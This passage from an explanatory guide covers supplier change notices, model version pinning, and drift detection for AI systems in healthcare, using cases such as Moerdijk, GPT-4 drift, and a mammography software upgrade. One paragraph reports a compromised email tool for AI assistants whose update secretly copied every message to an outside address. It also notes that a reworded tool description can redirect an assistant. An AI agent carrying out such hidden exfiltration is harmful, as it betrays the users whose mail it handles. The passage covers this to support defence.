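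Shell had other chances to question its belief. The safety data sheet for ethylbenzene, which Shell manufactured, warned of violent reactions with strong oxidisers. The catalyst's manufacturer recommended preparing the pellets with gas in letters sent in 2010 and 2013. This would have kept liquid ethylbenzene out of the step, but the manufacturer did not rule out other methods. The clearest warning came in April 2010 from the sister plant in Nanhai, China, where reactors filled with G22-2 overheated during the same stage of a restart and reached at least 685°C. The operators there suspected the ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigators blamed a hydrogen leak and did not look into the operators' suggestion.

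In 2014 Shell Moerdijk put the new catalyst through its management of change (MOC) procedure. The risk screeners assumed, from knowledge and experience, that it had the same properties as its predecessor, and they ordered no laboratory test. In *boom what happened*, a report by the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, a Shell safety engineer later explained that Shell had left the reaction out of its experimental programme because it considered the liquid inert. One lesson she drew was that design teams must let outsiders help review such programmes.

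*Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023), a one-page summary for chemical engineers, puts poor communication between supplier and operator first among five root causes. That ranking may overstate the supplier's role. The other causes include Shell's failure to re-test the catalyst, too few temperature sensors, and pressure relief that was too small for the reaction. The operators also warmed the reactors at a planned 50°C an hour. The design data called for 30°C, but their instructions omitted that figure. They fed in about 240 kilograms of nitrogen an hour to help spread the liquid, although the design figure was 475 and Shell later calculated that 1,700 was needed. An automatic valve then closed the gas outlet, and nobody reopened it.

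Tests after the accident further weaken the case against the supplier, because ethylbenzene reacted with all three catalysts Shell had used, including the original one from the 1977 test. The extra chromium(VI) made the reaction start more easily, but the original catalyst could also react once pellets dried out. Leveson also points out that the manufacturer could not judge the safety of its change without knowing the details of Shell's reactor. She still thinks it should have clearly alerted customers, and recommends that Shell's contracts require suppliers to report potentially critical changes. A Dutch court held Shell legally responsible and fined it €2.5 million for the explosion, in a judgment that also dealt with a toxic gas leak from the site (NL Times, *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion*, 2019).

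A proper notice from the supplier might not have prevented the explosion. Shell kept its belief about the catalyst even after a reactor reached 685°C, so it could easily have filed a letter about chromium without acting on it. The notice would have been more likely to help if Shell's records had contained an entry such as "ethylbenzene does not react with this catalyst; tested in 1977, pellets submerged, up to 130°C", and if someone had been responsible for checking each change against it. The buyer has to keep these records and make these checks, because only the buyer knows what it has assumed.

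The specification, like the pipe standard at Richmond, left out the property that mattered. In this case, the omission also gave the manufacturer a reason not to report the change. A buyer should therefore ask for notice of changes to the product and to how the supplier makes it, including changes that stay within the specification.

### How electronics and drug companies arrange it

Makers of electronic components send product change notices. The industry's current standard is JEDEC's *Customer Notification Standard for Product/Process Changes by Electronic Product Suppliers* (2025), known as J-STD-046A. Its predecessor, JEDEC's *Customer Notification of Product/Process Changes by Solid-State Suppliers* (2011), already required suppliers to have procedures for classifying changes, notifying customers, handling their responses and keeping records.

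Texas Instruments' *Product change notification (PCN)* policy is to notify customers of major changes that affect a product's form, fit or function, or that harm its quality or reliability. Before making the change, the company sends a tracking number, a contact, a list of affected products, a detailed description of the change, the reason for it, and its expected effects, good or bad. Altera promises at least 90 days' notice in its *Quality Policies*. Notices under the standard commonly give customers 30 days to acknowledge them and ask for samples, with silence counted as acceptance. Customers can object or stock up on the old part, but generally can't veto the change.

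Components often pass through several companies before they reach a factory. ECIA (2015), a trade body for component makers and distributors, describes how manufacturers notify their distributors and direct customers, and the distributors then notify their own customers. AI products have similar chains. A hospital may buy a dictation tool from a small software company, which rents a model through a cloud service from the company that trained it. The hospital will not hear about a new model unless each company passes on the notice.

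A weakness of the electronics rule is that the supplier decides whether a change is "major" and whether it affects function. At Moerdijk, for example, the catalyst's manufacturer could reasonably have concluded that its product still worked, since the catalyst was meant to speed up a reaction during normal production and the trouble arose in a warm-up step that Shell had designed.

Drug companies have stricter arrangements for the factories that make medicines on their behalf. The two sides sign a quality agreement, which sets out who is responsible for what. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2016 guidance, *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs: Quality Agreements*, advises them to settle in writing which changes the factory must report and which the drug company must approve first. These can include changes to raw materials, suppliers, sites or processes. Under the European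 Union's manufacturing rules, contractors must not make unauthorised changes that could harm quality. The two sides negotiate the notice period and any trial batches themselves.

A drug company can often refuse a supplier's change because the regulator's approval covers how the drug is made as well as what is in it. In the United States, the FDA must approve a major change to an approved process before the company distributes the altered product, and some moderate changes require 30 days' notice. If a factory changed a process without telling its client, the client's product could become illegal to sell. Few buyers of AI have similar regulation to help them refuse a supplier's change.

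### Hosted models: fixed names and moving names

Operators who use a hosted-model service name the model they want in each request. Some names refer to one version for as long as the supplier offers it, and using such a name is called version pinning. Other names are aliases, which the supplier can move to a newer version. An operator who uses an alias agrees in advance to upstream changes on dates the supplier chooses.

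The table lists terms from the suppliers' developer documentation as of the second half of 2025. Suppliers revise these pages often, so an operator should check the current terms when it signs and copy them into its record.

| Service | Name that stays fixed | Name that can move | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model name with a date | Shorter alias | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
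| OpenAI | Model name with a date | Same name without the date | Set model by model; three months for the GPT-4.5 preview |
| Google's Gemini API | "Stable" model name, which Google says usually does not change | "Latest" alias, with two weeks' notice by email before a switch | Dates on a public list |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI | Version number, with automatic upgrades turned off | Default version, with automatic upgrades on | At least 60 days; 30 days for previews |
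| Amazon Bedrock | Model name with a version | Not usual | At least six months |

Suppliers eventually retire pinned versions too. On the retirement date, requests to the old name fail or, on some services, go to a replacement. Pinning lets the operator know the date of the change in advance, but the operator still needs enough notice to prepare. Suppose the hospital with the drug-dose assistant needs 14 days to rerun its stored questions on a new model, 21 days for pharmacists to read a sample of the answers, 14 days to get approval and 28 days to introduce the model ward by ward, for a total of 77 days. Sixty days' notice would be 17 days too short, and two weeks' notice would cover only the first task. The hospital would do better to start testing when the supplier releases a likely successor, which often happens months before it announces the old model's retirement.

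Chip buyers have more ways to cope with a discontinued product than operators of hosted models do. An older JEDEC standard on discontinued products requires the supplier to provide information and technical data that help customers find another source. If a customer asks, the supplier must also negotiate over other feasible options, such as selling the technology and tooling or setting aside a stock of unfinished chips. Operators cannot stockpile answers from a hosted model. The closest equivalent is a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that training produces), because the operator can keep a copy and run it for as long as it likes.

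### The dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was the first well-known attempt to measure such changes from outside. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy when asked whether certain numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its short programs that would run as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

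The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the first test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking anything. They argued that the model's usual answer had changed and that the test could not show a loss of ability. They also pointed out that the June version had started putting formatting marks around the programs it wrote. These marks stopped the code from running if someone pasted in the whole answer, and the test never checked whether the code itself was correct.

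Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the prime test with a mix of prime and non-prime numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about as good as random guessing. So the drop on that task was real, though much smaller than the first figures suggested, and it is weak evidence about the model's general ability.

The argument over ability matters less to an operator than it did to the press, because a program that expected bare code would have broken in June even if the new model was better at programming. OpenAI announced the switch on 13 June and planned to move the undated names to the new model on 27 June, so customers who used those names had two weeks' notice. Customers who had pinned the March version could keep using it for the time being. These models are now obsolete, but the same kind of break can occur whenever an alias moves. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw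 an update to GPT-4o within days.

### Changes behind a pinned name

Pinning fixes the model's weights, but a hosted model's answers also depend on the computers it runs on, the software that runs it, and the system that assigns each request to a computer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how faults in these parts made answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September, even though customers had changed nothing and the model names were the same.

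The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. A customer whose request went to a wrong server was likely to get the same server again, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none.

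The other two faults came from changes on 25 August. One was a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally made the model produce unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. In the other, a change to the code that picks each next word exposed a hidden error in the software that translates programs for Google's chips, and the system sometimes dropped the most likely word.

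Anthropic's tests did not detect the degradation users were reporting. The company explained that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the problem in test scores, and that the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen bad answers. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

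Anthropic could not have warned customers of these faults in advance, whatever their contracts required, because it did not know about them. It could have announced the routine changes that triggered them, but a large service changes its software and traffic rules constantly, and customers notified of every change would soon stop reading the notices. A more useful contract clause would require the supplier to report a fault promptly once it is confirmed, with the dates, the models and, if possible, the customer's own affected requests. A hospital could then check the dose answers it received on those days.

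### Tools that change

An assistant that uses tools also depends on the suppliers of those tools. Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model uses to determine when to call the tool and what to send. A supplier who rewords the description can therefore alter the assistant's behaviour without changing the model or the tool's code. If the dose calculator's description changed from "for adults" to "for patients", the model might start to use it for children.

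The protocol allows a tool server to send a message when its list of tools changes. This message gives no advance warning, and the receiving software may simply load the new list. An operator can store a hash of each approved tool description and block any tool whose description has changed until someone reviews the difference.

Comparing tool descriptions does not help when only the code changes. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a free tool that let assistants send email. After fifteen versions that worked as users expected, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The change reached operators who accepted updates automatically, but not those who had pinned an earlier version. Pinning also holds back security fixes, so somebody still has to review new versions regularly. When a tool runs on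 its supplier's computers, the operator cannot pin the code and has to rely on notice from the supplier and on checks of what the tool returns.

### What Article 25 asks of suppliers

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that sort job applicants. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

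The article does not set a notice period, list the changes that a supplier must report, or give the buyer a right to refuse them. A provider can argue that it needs notice to comply, since it must keep its technical documentation current and manage risks throughout the system's life. That seems a good argument, but the two companies still have to agree on a notice period in days. The article also protects the supplier's trade secrets, which could limit how much a notice reveals.

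A hospital that uses a high-risk system is usually a "deployer" under the Act, and Article 25(4) does not give it an agreement with the component's supplier. It benefits only if the provider passes the information on. However, the hospital may become the provider itself if it puts its own name on the system, changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, or substantially modifies the system.

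Article 53 separately requires companies that offer general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to businesses that build on those models. This is useful, but as with the safety data sheet at Moerdijk, the right figure can be in a current document that the customer has no particular reason to reopen.

### Clauses to ask for, and what small buyers can do

The clauses below draw on the cases above. The last column is for operators who cannot get the clause.

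| Clause | Reason for it | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of any planned change that could alter outputs, even within the specification | The catalyst at Moerdijk met its specification | Pin every version, and have a named person read the supplier's change log each week |
| At least 90 days' notice, except for urgent security fixes, which the supplier reports the same day | The buyer needs time to test | Start testing when a successor appears |
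| A description of what changed, why, and the expected effects, with test results | "General improvements" gives a reviewer nothing to check | Treat the effects as unknown and do a full review |
| Access to the old and new versions side by side during the notice period | This is the equivalent of samples | Save the old version's answers to a fixed set of questions while it is still available |
| A right to postpone the change, or to leave without a penalty | The new version may fail the buyer's tests | Avoid long commitments, and keep a tested alternative |
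| A prompt report of faults that affected outputs, with dates | Anthropic's faults in 2025 were not planned changes | Keep dated logs of requests and answers |
| A duty to pass on notices from the supplier's own suppliers | Notices can get lost along a chain | Ask which models and services the product uses, and follow those directly |

Notices should go to a role, such as "clinical lead for the alert", with a deputy, because a notice sent to a named person may go unread after that person leaves. The buyer should also tell the supplier which properties the buyer depends on, at least where the supplier is small enough to act on this.

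Small buyers generally cannot obtain these terms by bargaining individually. A clinic that spends a few hundred euros a month on a hosted model will get the standard terms and won't be able to change them. Even a company as large as Shell agreed to a specification that left out the property it needed. The first two clauses and the right to postpone are probably the hardest to get, since they restrict how the supplier runs its whole service.

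Small customers can get much of this protection without bargaining. Electronics firms send them change notices under a common standard and published policies. Any customer can likewise use dated model names and retirement notices. Small buyers can also compare sellers' terms. On the 2025 terms, someone who rented a Claude model through Amazon could expect longer notice of its retirement than someone who rented it from Anthropic directly. Hospitals can buy jointly and ask for the clauses as a group.

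The clinic could also use a downloadable model, which would give it complete control over the version. But it would need people to run and secure the computers, and it might have to accept a weaker model. For a small clinic, this could easily create more risk than it removes.

Some dependencies will still come with no promise of notice. The operator should write "no notice" in their entries and consider this when deciding what the system may do. For example, an assistant that uses a moving alias, a model name the supplier can point to a new version, may be good enough to draft letters that a doctor reads before signing, but it should not calculate doses that nobody checks.

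## Detecting changes that nobody announced

A supplier can only warn the people it knows depend on its product. The engineer who upgrades an X-ray machine may have no idea that an AI system reads the images, and the staff who run the AI may never hear about the upgrade. If they don't, they have to find the change in their own data. A study of breast screening in Scotland shows how this can happen.

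### The mammography upgrade in Scotland

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that ran Mia, a commercial AI system, on 55,916 breast screens from the Grampian region, dated April 2016 to March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1. Human readers had already decided these women's results, so the AI's mistakes affected nobody. The same version of Mia read every image, and the images came from five X-ray units of the same make and model. The researchers knew of no differences between the units when they began.

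The researchers first adjusted the threshold to 0.2938 to suit the region. At that threshold, the AI's recall rate jumped on four of the five units, on a different date for each. The researchers found the explanation in the image headers, the part of each image file that records details such as the machine and its software version. The jumps coincided with an upgrade of the units' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The AI's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software and between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new.

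This is only a correlation, but the staggered dates make it convincing. If a change in the women or the season had been the cause, all the units should have jumped at the same time. In pooled figures, though, the staggered jumps could have looked like gradual drift.

The human readers gave no warning because the upgrade did not make their work harder. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. That reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) rose from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) from 95.1% to 95.6%. The upgrade included several image enhancements, but a radiologist can still recognise a tumour in a slightly different picture.

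The study also reports a much higher recall rate of 47.7%, but this came mainly from using the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, which nobody had tested on this model of X-ray unit. The upgrade can explain only part of the rate, because only 10,256 of the screens came after it. Even if the AI had recalled all of those women, it would still have recalled 36% of the women screened before the upgrade. So the threshold was badly wrong for these machines from the start, and the upgrade then made any single threshold unsuitable.

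The manufacturer responded by setting a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. A woman with a score of 0.35 would be recalled on the old software but not on the new. On the 45,444 screens that the manufacturer had not used for calibration, the two thresholds brought the recall rate down to 13.0%. The AI would have found 277 of the 303 cancers, compared with 298 at the preset threshold and 261 for the first reader. With the new thresholds, it would have made about 16,000 fewer recalls than at the preset threshold but missed 21 more cancers. The recall rate was still above the 9% that British screening standards allow, although that limit applies to two readers working together.

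Later studies have found both effects in other settings. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on 115,973 women in England. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the model of X-ray unit used in Grampian and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same maker. This resembles the problem with Mia's preset threshold, because the difference was between machines rather than before and after an upgrade.

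In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) simulated a change closer to the upgrade itself, a software update that sharpened the images. The team included staff of Mia's manufacturer. The simulated update immediately changed the balance between sensitivity and specificity. In experiments with different scanners, the models still ranked cancers above healthy cases about as well as before, but the old thresholds no longer gave the intended balance. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully report that its model "still works" on a new scanner while a clinic using the old threshold recalled far too many women.

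### How long detection takes

Suppose a programme normally recalls 11% of women, and an unannounced upgrade raises this to 30%. In the next 50 screens, the programme would expect 50 × 0.11 = 5.5 recalls if nothing had changed, but it gets about 15. The standard deviation of the expected number is

√(50 × 0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 2.2,

so 15 recalls is (15 − 5.5)/2.2 ≈ 4.3 standard deviations too many. The exact binomial probability of 15 or more recalls by chance is about 1 in 4,600.

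An alarm set at 15 would still miss the change nearly half the time, because a true rate of 30% often produces only 13 or 14 recalls in 50. An alarm set at 12 would have an 86% chance of catching it in the first 50 screens, but would also go off in about 0.7% of normal blocks of 50. Grampian does about 1,550 screens a month, or about 370 blocks a year, so it could expect two or three false alarms a year.

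Other changes take much longer to detect. For a rate that moves from *p*₀ to *p*₁, an alarm this strict needs roughly

*n* ≈ [(2.46√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 1.08√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

cases. The number 2.46 corresponds to the false-alarm rate of 0.7%, and 1.08 to the 86% chance of detection. The difference between the rates is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, so halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the wait.

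Screening finds cancers much less often than it recalls women. At 8 cancers per 1,000 screens, 50 screens contain 0.4 cancers on average. If the AI's sensitivity falls from 91% to 80%, the formula gives about 107 cancers, or roughly 13,400 screens, to detect the drop.

| Change | Screens needed | One unit, 350 screens a month | Whole programme, 1,550 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rises from 11% to 30% | About 50 | 4 days | 1 day |
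| Recall falls from 11% to 4% | About 200 | 2½ weeks | 4 days |
| Recall rises from 11% to 13% | About 3,200 | 9 months | 2 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 91% to 80% | About 13,400 | More than 3 years | Nearly 9 months |

The last column assumes that every unit changes on the same day. The large fall in recall takes four times as long to detect as the large rise, and a fall is more likely to mean missed cancers.

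Even nine months is optimistic for sensitivity, because it assumes that the programme soon learns of each cancer the AI missed. If a human also reads every image, the programme will learn of many of these cancers within weeks. A cancer that everyone missed is found only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening, which in Britain is three years later. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. They estimate that this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

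Recall rates are therefore useful as an early substitute for outcomes. Kelly and colleagues used them this way when they ran Google's system at 12 London sites from November 2023 to February 2024, without showing its results to the people making decisions. They had set its thresholds using data mostly from years earlier. After two weeks the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team wanted the system's rate to be at most two percentage points above the first readers' rate, so it raised the thresholds. The system's rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at both services, which met the target at the first service but was still well above it at the second.

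The same study found that both the AI's results and the readers' varied widely from week to week. The calculation above allows only for chance, so a real programme would have more false alarms than calculated. One remedy is to monitor the gap between the AI's recall rate and the human readers'. If an unusual group of women attends one week, both rates may rise, but in Grampian only the AI's rate rose. Although the readers did not notice the upgrade, their steady recall rate would have been good evidence that the mix of women attending had not changed.

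### Four layers of detection

No single check is both fast and broad, so an operator needs several. The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Layer | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and metadata checks | New scanner software, on the first image | Changes that leave the version number alone | A few days to set up, little to run |
| Format checks | Missing fields, new codes, changed units, old values | Wrong values that look normal | Some days per feed, plus upkeep |
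| Input distributions | Shifts spread over many patients, such as a new test kit | Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes; small groups | An analyst's time, false alarms, weeks of data |
| Output and outcome rates | Changes large enough to alter decisions or results | The cause; for rare outcomes, most changes for months | Outputs are cheap, but following up outcomes is expensive |

**Version and metadata checks.** In Grampian, a short program that compared each image header with the hospital's record would have raised an alarm at the first image from version 1.8, 50 screens earlier than the recall rate, and would have identified the cause. This check should come first because it takes little effort, but it depends on the header containing the relevant fact. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) reports that image noise and the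 filter used to build a scan affect AI that looks for lung nodules, and that headers may not show these differences. The researchers recovered them from the pixels themselves. Similarly, a blood test record may include the result but not the kit that produced it.

**Format checks.** The classic example of a failure at this layer comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which replaced its intensive care record system in 2008. The new system gave every measurement a new code. Heart rate, for instance, changed from 211 to 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used 21,877 intensive care stays to test how this would have affected models that predict deaths or long stays. The models were trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, with performance measured by AUROC. For deaths, this is the probability that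 a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. With one common type of model, AUROC fell by as much as 0.29 for predicting deaths and by 0.10 for predicting long stays.

A heart rate recorded under an unknown code reaches the model as a missing value. The researchers' programs filled such gaps automatically, as many real systems do, so the models still produced a plausible score for every patient. More than 90% of the hourly values were already missing because staff do not run every test every hour, so a check on the total share of missing data might have shown little change. A count of recorded values for each field would have shown that the number of heart rate readings had dropped to zero.

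Nestor and colleagues also had experts group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, such as "heart rate", before training. The falls in AUROC then shrank to 0.06 for deaths and 0.03 for long stays. This is a good way to build a model, but the experts knew the codes of both systems when they made the groups. A hospital would get the same protection only if somebody knew about the switch and added the new codes that day. Even when the researchers retrained the models that used the raw codes every year on all earlier data, most did not recover quickly, and the one that began to recover needed about two years of new records.

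Format checks should also cover the age of each value. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes an early-warning system in an intensive care unit in Bern whose risk estimates fell as the latest laboratory results got older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Doctors at the bedside could not see the pattern. If a laboratory feed stopped for a day, such a system might therefore rate its patients as safer even though every input was still in the right format and range.

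**Input distributions.** Noori and colleagues also report a change that no format check could have found. Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients a nurse should contact. One of its 48 inputs is the patient's latest result for LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new LDH test kit. The monitoring system detected a shift in the results in mid-2023, and investigators traced it to the kit.

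The switch happened in one month, but the model's input drifted over the next 18 months because a patient's "latest result" still came from the old kit until the patient had another test. The harm would have been small. In Clalit's simulation, about 1% of patients had a risk estimate wrong by more than one percentage point after 18 months without a correction. LDH mattered little to the model, but the same shift in a more important input could have changed which patients got a call from a nurse.

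Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for such shifts in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detector fed patients' data to a model trained on older records and tested whether the pattern of its outputs had changed, so it didn't need to know who had died. At one hospital it found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (which helps to rule out blood clots). A monitor that checked only the values of the test results could have missed this change. The mortality model's AUROC for patients with lung disease fell by 0.12.

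Two other hospitals in the study upgraded their troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the detector found no shift. Either the upgrade had little effect on this model or the detector could not pick up the effect. The results also depended on the time window. The detector found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

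Small hospitals will find this layer the hardest because they have fewer images. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depends heavily on the number of images available. The operator should compare each window with the original test data, as with the population stability index. It should also concentrate on the inputs that most affect decisions, because testing 48 inputs every week at the usual 5% level will produce two or three false alarms a week on average.

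**Output and outcome rates.** The recall rate belongs to this layer. It can catch a change that passed through all the other layers, provided that the change moves enough decisions. To catch a small but lasting change, an operator can use a cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), a method from factory quality control. Kundu (2025) applied it to mammography AI, and Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, applied it to medical images more generally. After each block of screens, the operator updates a running total:

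*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

Here *x*ₜ is the number of recalls in the latest block, and *k* is an allowance slightly above the normal number. If the normal number is 5.5 per block, *k* might be 6.5. A block with 8 or more recalls is not unusual, because chance alone produces one about every six blocks. But if every block has 8, the total grows by 1.5 per block and passes an alarm limit of 10 at the seventh block, after 350 screens. In normal operation, most blocks have fewer than 6.5 recalls, which pulls the total back towards zero.

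An AI can stop working properly without its recall rate changing. If a scanner fault made its scores nearly random, the AI could still recall 11% of women, but they would mostly be the wrong women. The operator can detect this only from outcomes, so it has to follow them up even though they arrive late. Until then, complaints and ratings from users can help, although they are patchy. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform on which doctors at one hospital rated 14.9% of the AI's reports over 13 weeks.

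### Fixed test questions for hosted models

A hosted model can change even when the operator has pinned its version. To check for changes, the operator can ask the model the same questions every day and compare the answers. The hospital with the drug-dose assistant might keep 100 questions whose correct answers its pharmacists have agreed on. The set should include the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, and the daily check should cover the layout of each answer as well as the dose.

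Unannounced changes are hard to detect because a model can answer the same question differently even when nobody has changed anything. Some of this variation is deliberate. Models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the computers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips.

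If the assistant has a 90% chance of getting each of the 100 questions right, its daily score has a standard deviation of 3, so a drop from 90 to 86 is no cause for alarm. If it always gets 80 of the questions right and gets the other 20 right half the time, the average is still 90, but the standard deviation is 2.2. The hospital has to measure the variation to know which is closer to the truth, so it should run the whole set about 20 times when it first approves a version. It can then check individual questions against those runs too. If the assistant answered a question about children's paracetamol correctly all 20 times and now gets it wrong three days running, somebody should investigate, whatever the total score.

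Tests are likely to miss faults that affect a small share of requests. When Anthropic misrouted some requests in 2025, a daily run of 100 test questions would at first have met the fault less than once on average, and about 16 times when the fault was at its worst. Because requests from the same customer tended to go to the same server, a hospital should also send its test questions through the same account and software as its real ones.

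Running the questions is cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that asking 100 multiple-choice questions every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so asking them once a day would cost about $14 a year. Longer answers cost more, and if a pharmacist has to read them, the pharmacist's time will cost far more than the model.

Chauvin and colleagues found an even cheaper way to tell whether a model has changed at all. They send it a single letter, "x", and record the probabilities it assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply. These probabilities vary a little from one request to the next, so the method compares averages over many requests. It costs about 14 cents a year per model and can detect a single small step of extra training. The team tracked 189 hosted models hourly for over four months and found 37 likely changes. The method needs these probabilities, but only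 23% of the models the team could reach through a large marketplace revealed them.

A newer method needs only the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where the model is almost exactly torn between two first words. If the model's internal scores for the two words differ by *g*, and these are the only real candidates, then at temperature *τ* it picks the higher-scoring one with probability

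1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*τ*)).

Suppose *τ* is 0.01, and a small update raises *g* by 0.01. For an ordinary prompt with *g* = 2, the model picks the same word essentially every time before and after the update, so the test can't detect the update. For a tied prompt with *g* = 0, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. In 20 repeated answers, an even split becomes roughly 15 to 5, and a few such prompts together give clear evidence of a change. The team finds tied prompts by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. In tests on 131 hosted models, this method found tied prompts for most of them and cost about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier method that also used only answers.

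Neither method shows whether the model has become worse at calculating doses. Both also respond to changes that would make no difference to a nurse, and a supplier that often adjusts its software could set them off every few weeks. It is sensible to run one of them hourly and the dose questions daily, and to repeat the dose questions immediately whenever the hourly test detects a change.

### What an alarm should start

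An alarm should open a change event after the fact, with the review that the change has skipped. De Vries and colleagues themselves recommend that quality assurance for screening AI include "change management". The owner's work has a natural order:

1. Protect the people affected now. In a screening programme, this may mean that a second human reads every image until the owner understands the change.
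2. Check that the alarm is real, for example by looking at the next 50 screens and at the human readers' rate.
3. Find the date and the cause. Split the figures by machine, site and software version, and ask the laboratory, the maintenance engineers and the supplier what they changed.
4. Find the cases between the change and the alarm, and decide which ones need a second look.
5. Put the change through a full review, and enter the new version and its evidence in the record.

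The third step is worth doing in full, even when the monitoring figures seem to explain the change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) argues that a statistical description of a shift can leave its cause ambiguous. For example, a rise in scores might mean that the scanner now produces sharper images, or that a clinic has started to invite women at higher risk. Sharper images call for a new threshold. But if the women are at higher risk, the AI may be right to recall more of them, and a new threshold would cause it to miss cancers.

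Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method that corrects the scores automatically by stretching the new ones until their distribution matches the old one. It worked well with as few as 250 cases and didn't require knowing which women had cancer. That is valuable when a scanner changes, because waiting for enough confirmed cancers could take years. The main objection to automatic correction is that the method would make the same correction if the women being screened had changed and the scanner had not. An operator could reasonably use it as a temporary measure once the image headers have confirmed an upgrade.

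The fourth step requires good logs. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log entry for each use of a medical AI system, including the time, the model's version, the inputs, the output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. For large files such as X-rays, the entry needs only a reference that lets staff find the image. With such a log, a programme that discovers an upgrade three weeks late can list every woman screened on the new software and rerun her images at a corrected threshold. If scores had fallen after the upgrade, staff would first check the women whom the AI had cleared with scores just below the old threshold.

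The PACS-AI platform builds part of this response into its software. When a monitored figure crosses its limit, the platform retests the model in silent mode, running it on real cases without showing doctors the results. If that does not resolve the problem, the hospital goes back to an earlier version of the model. This helps when the model itself has changed, but it would not have helped in Grampian, where the AI version stayed the same throughout. The owner there would have had to choose between setting a new threshold and asking the engineers to restore the old scanner software.

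## Reviewing the hazards and choosing the tests

When a change needs a full review, someone has to work out how it could cause harm and which tests would reveal the hazards. An operator that hasn't identified a hazard can test for weeks and still miss it. Staff at two chemical plants and at OpenAI ran tests before going ahead, and in each case the tests didn't reveal the problem.

### A new supplier's aluminium hydroxide

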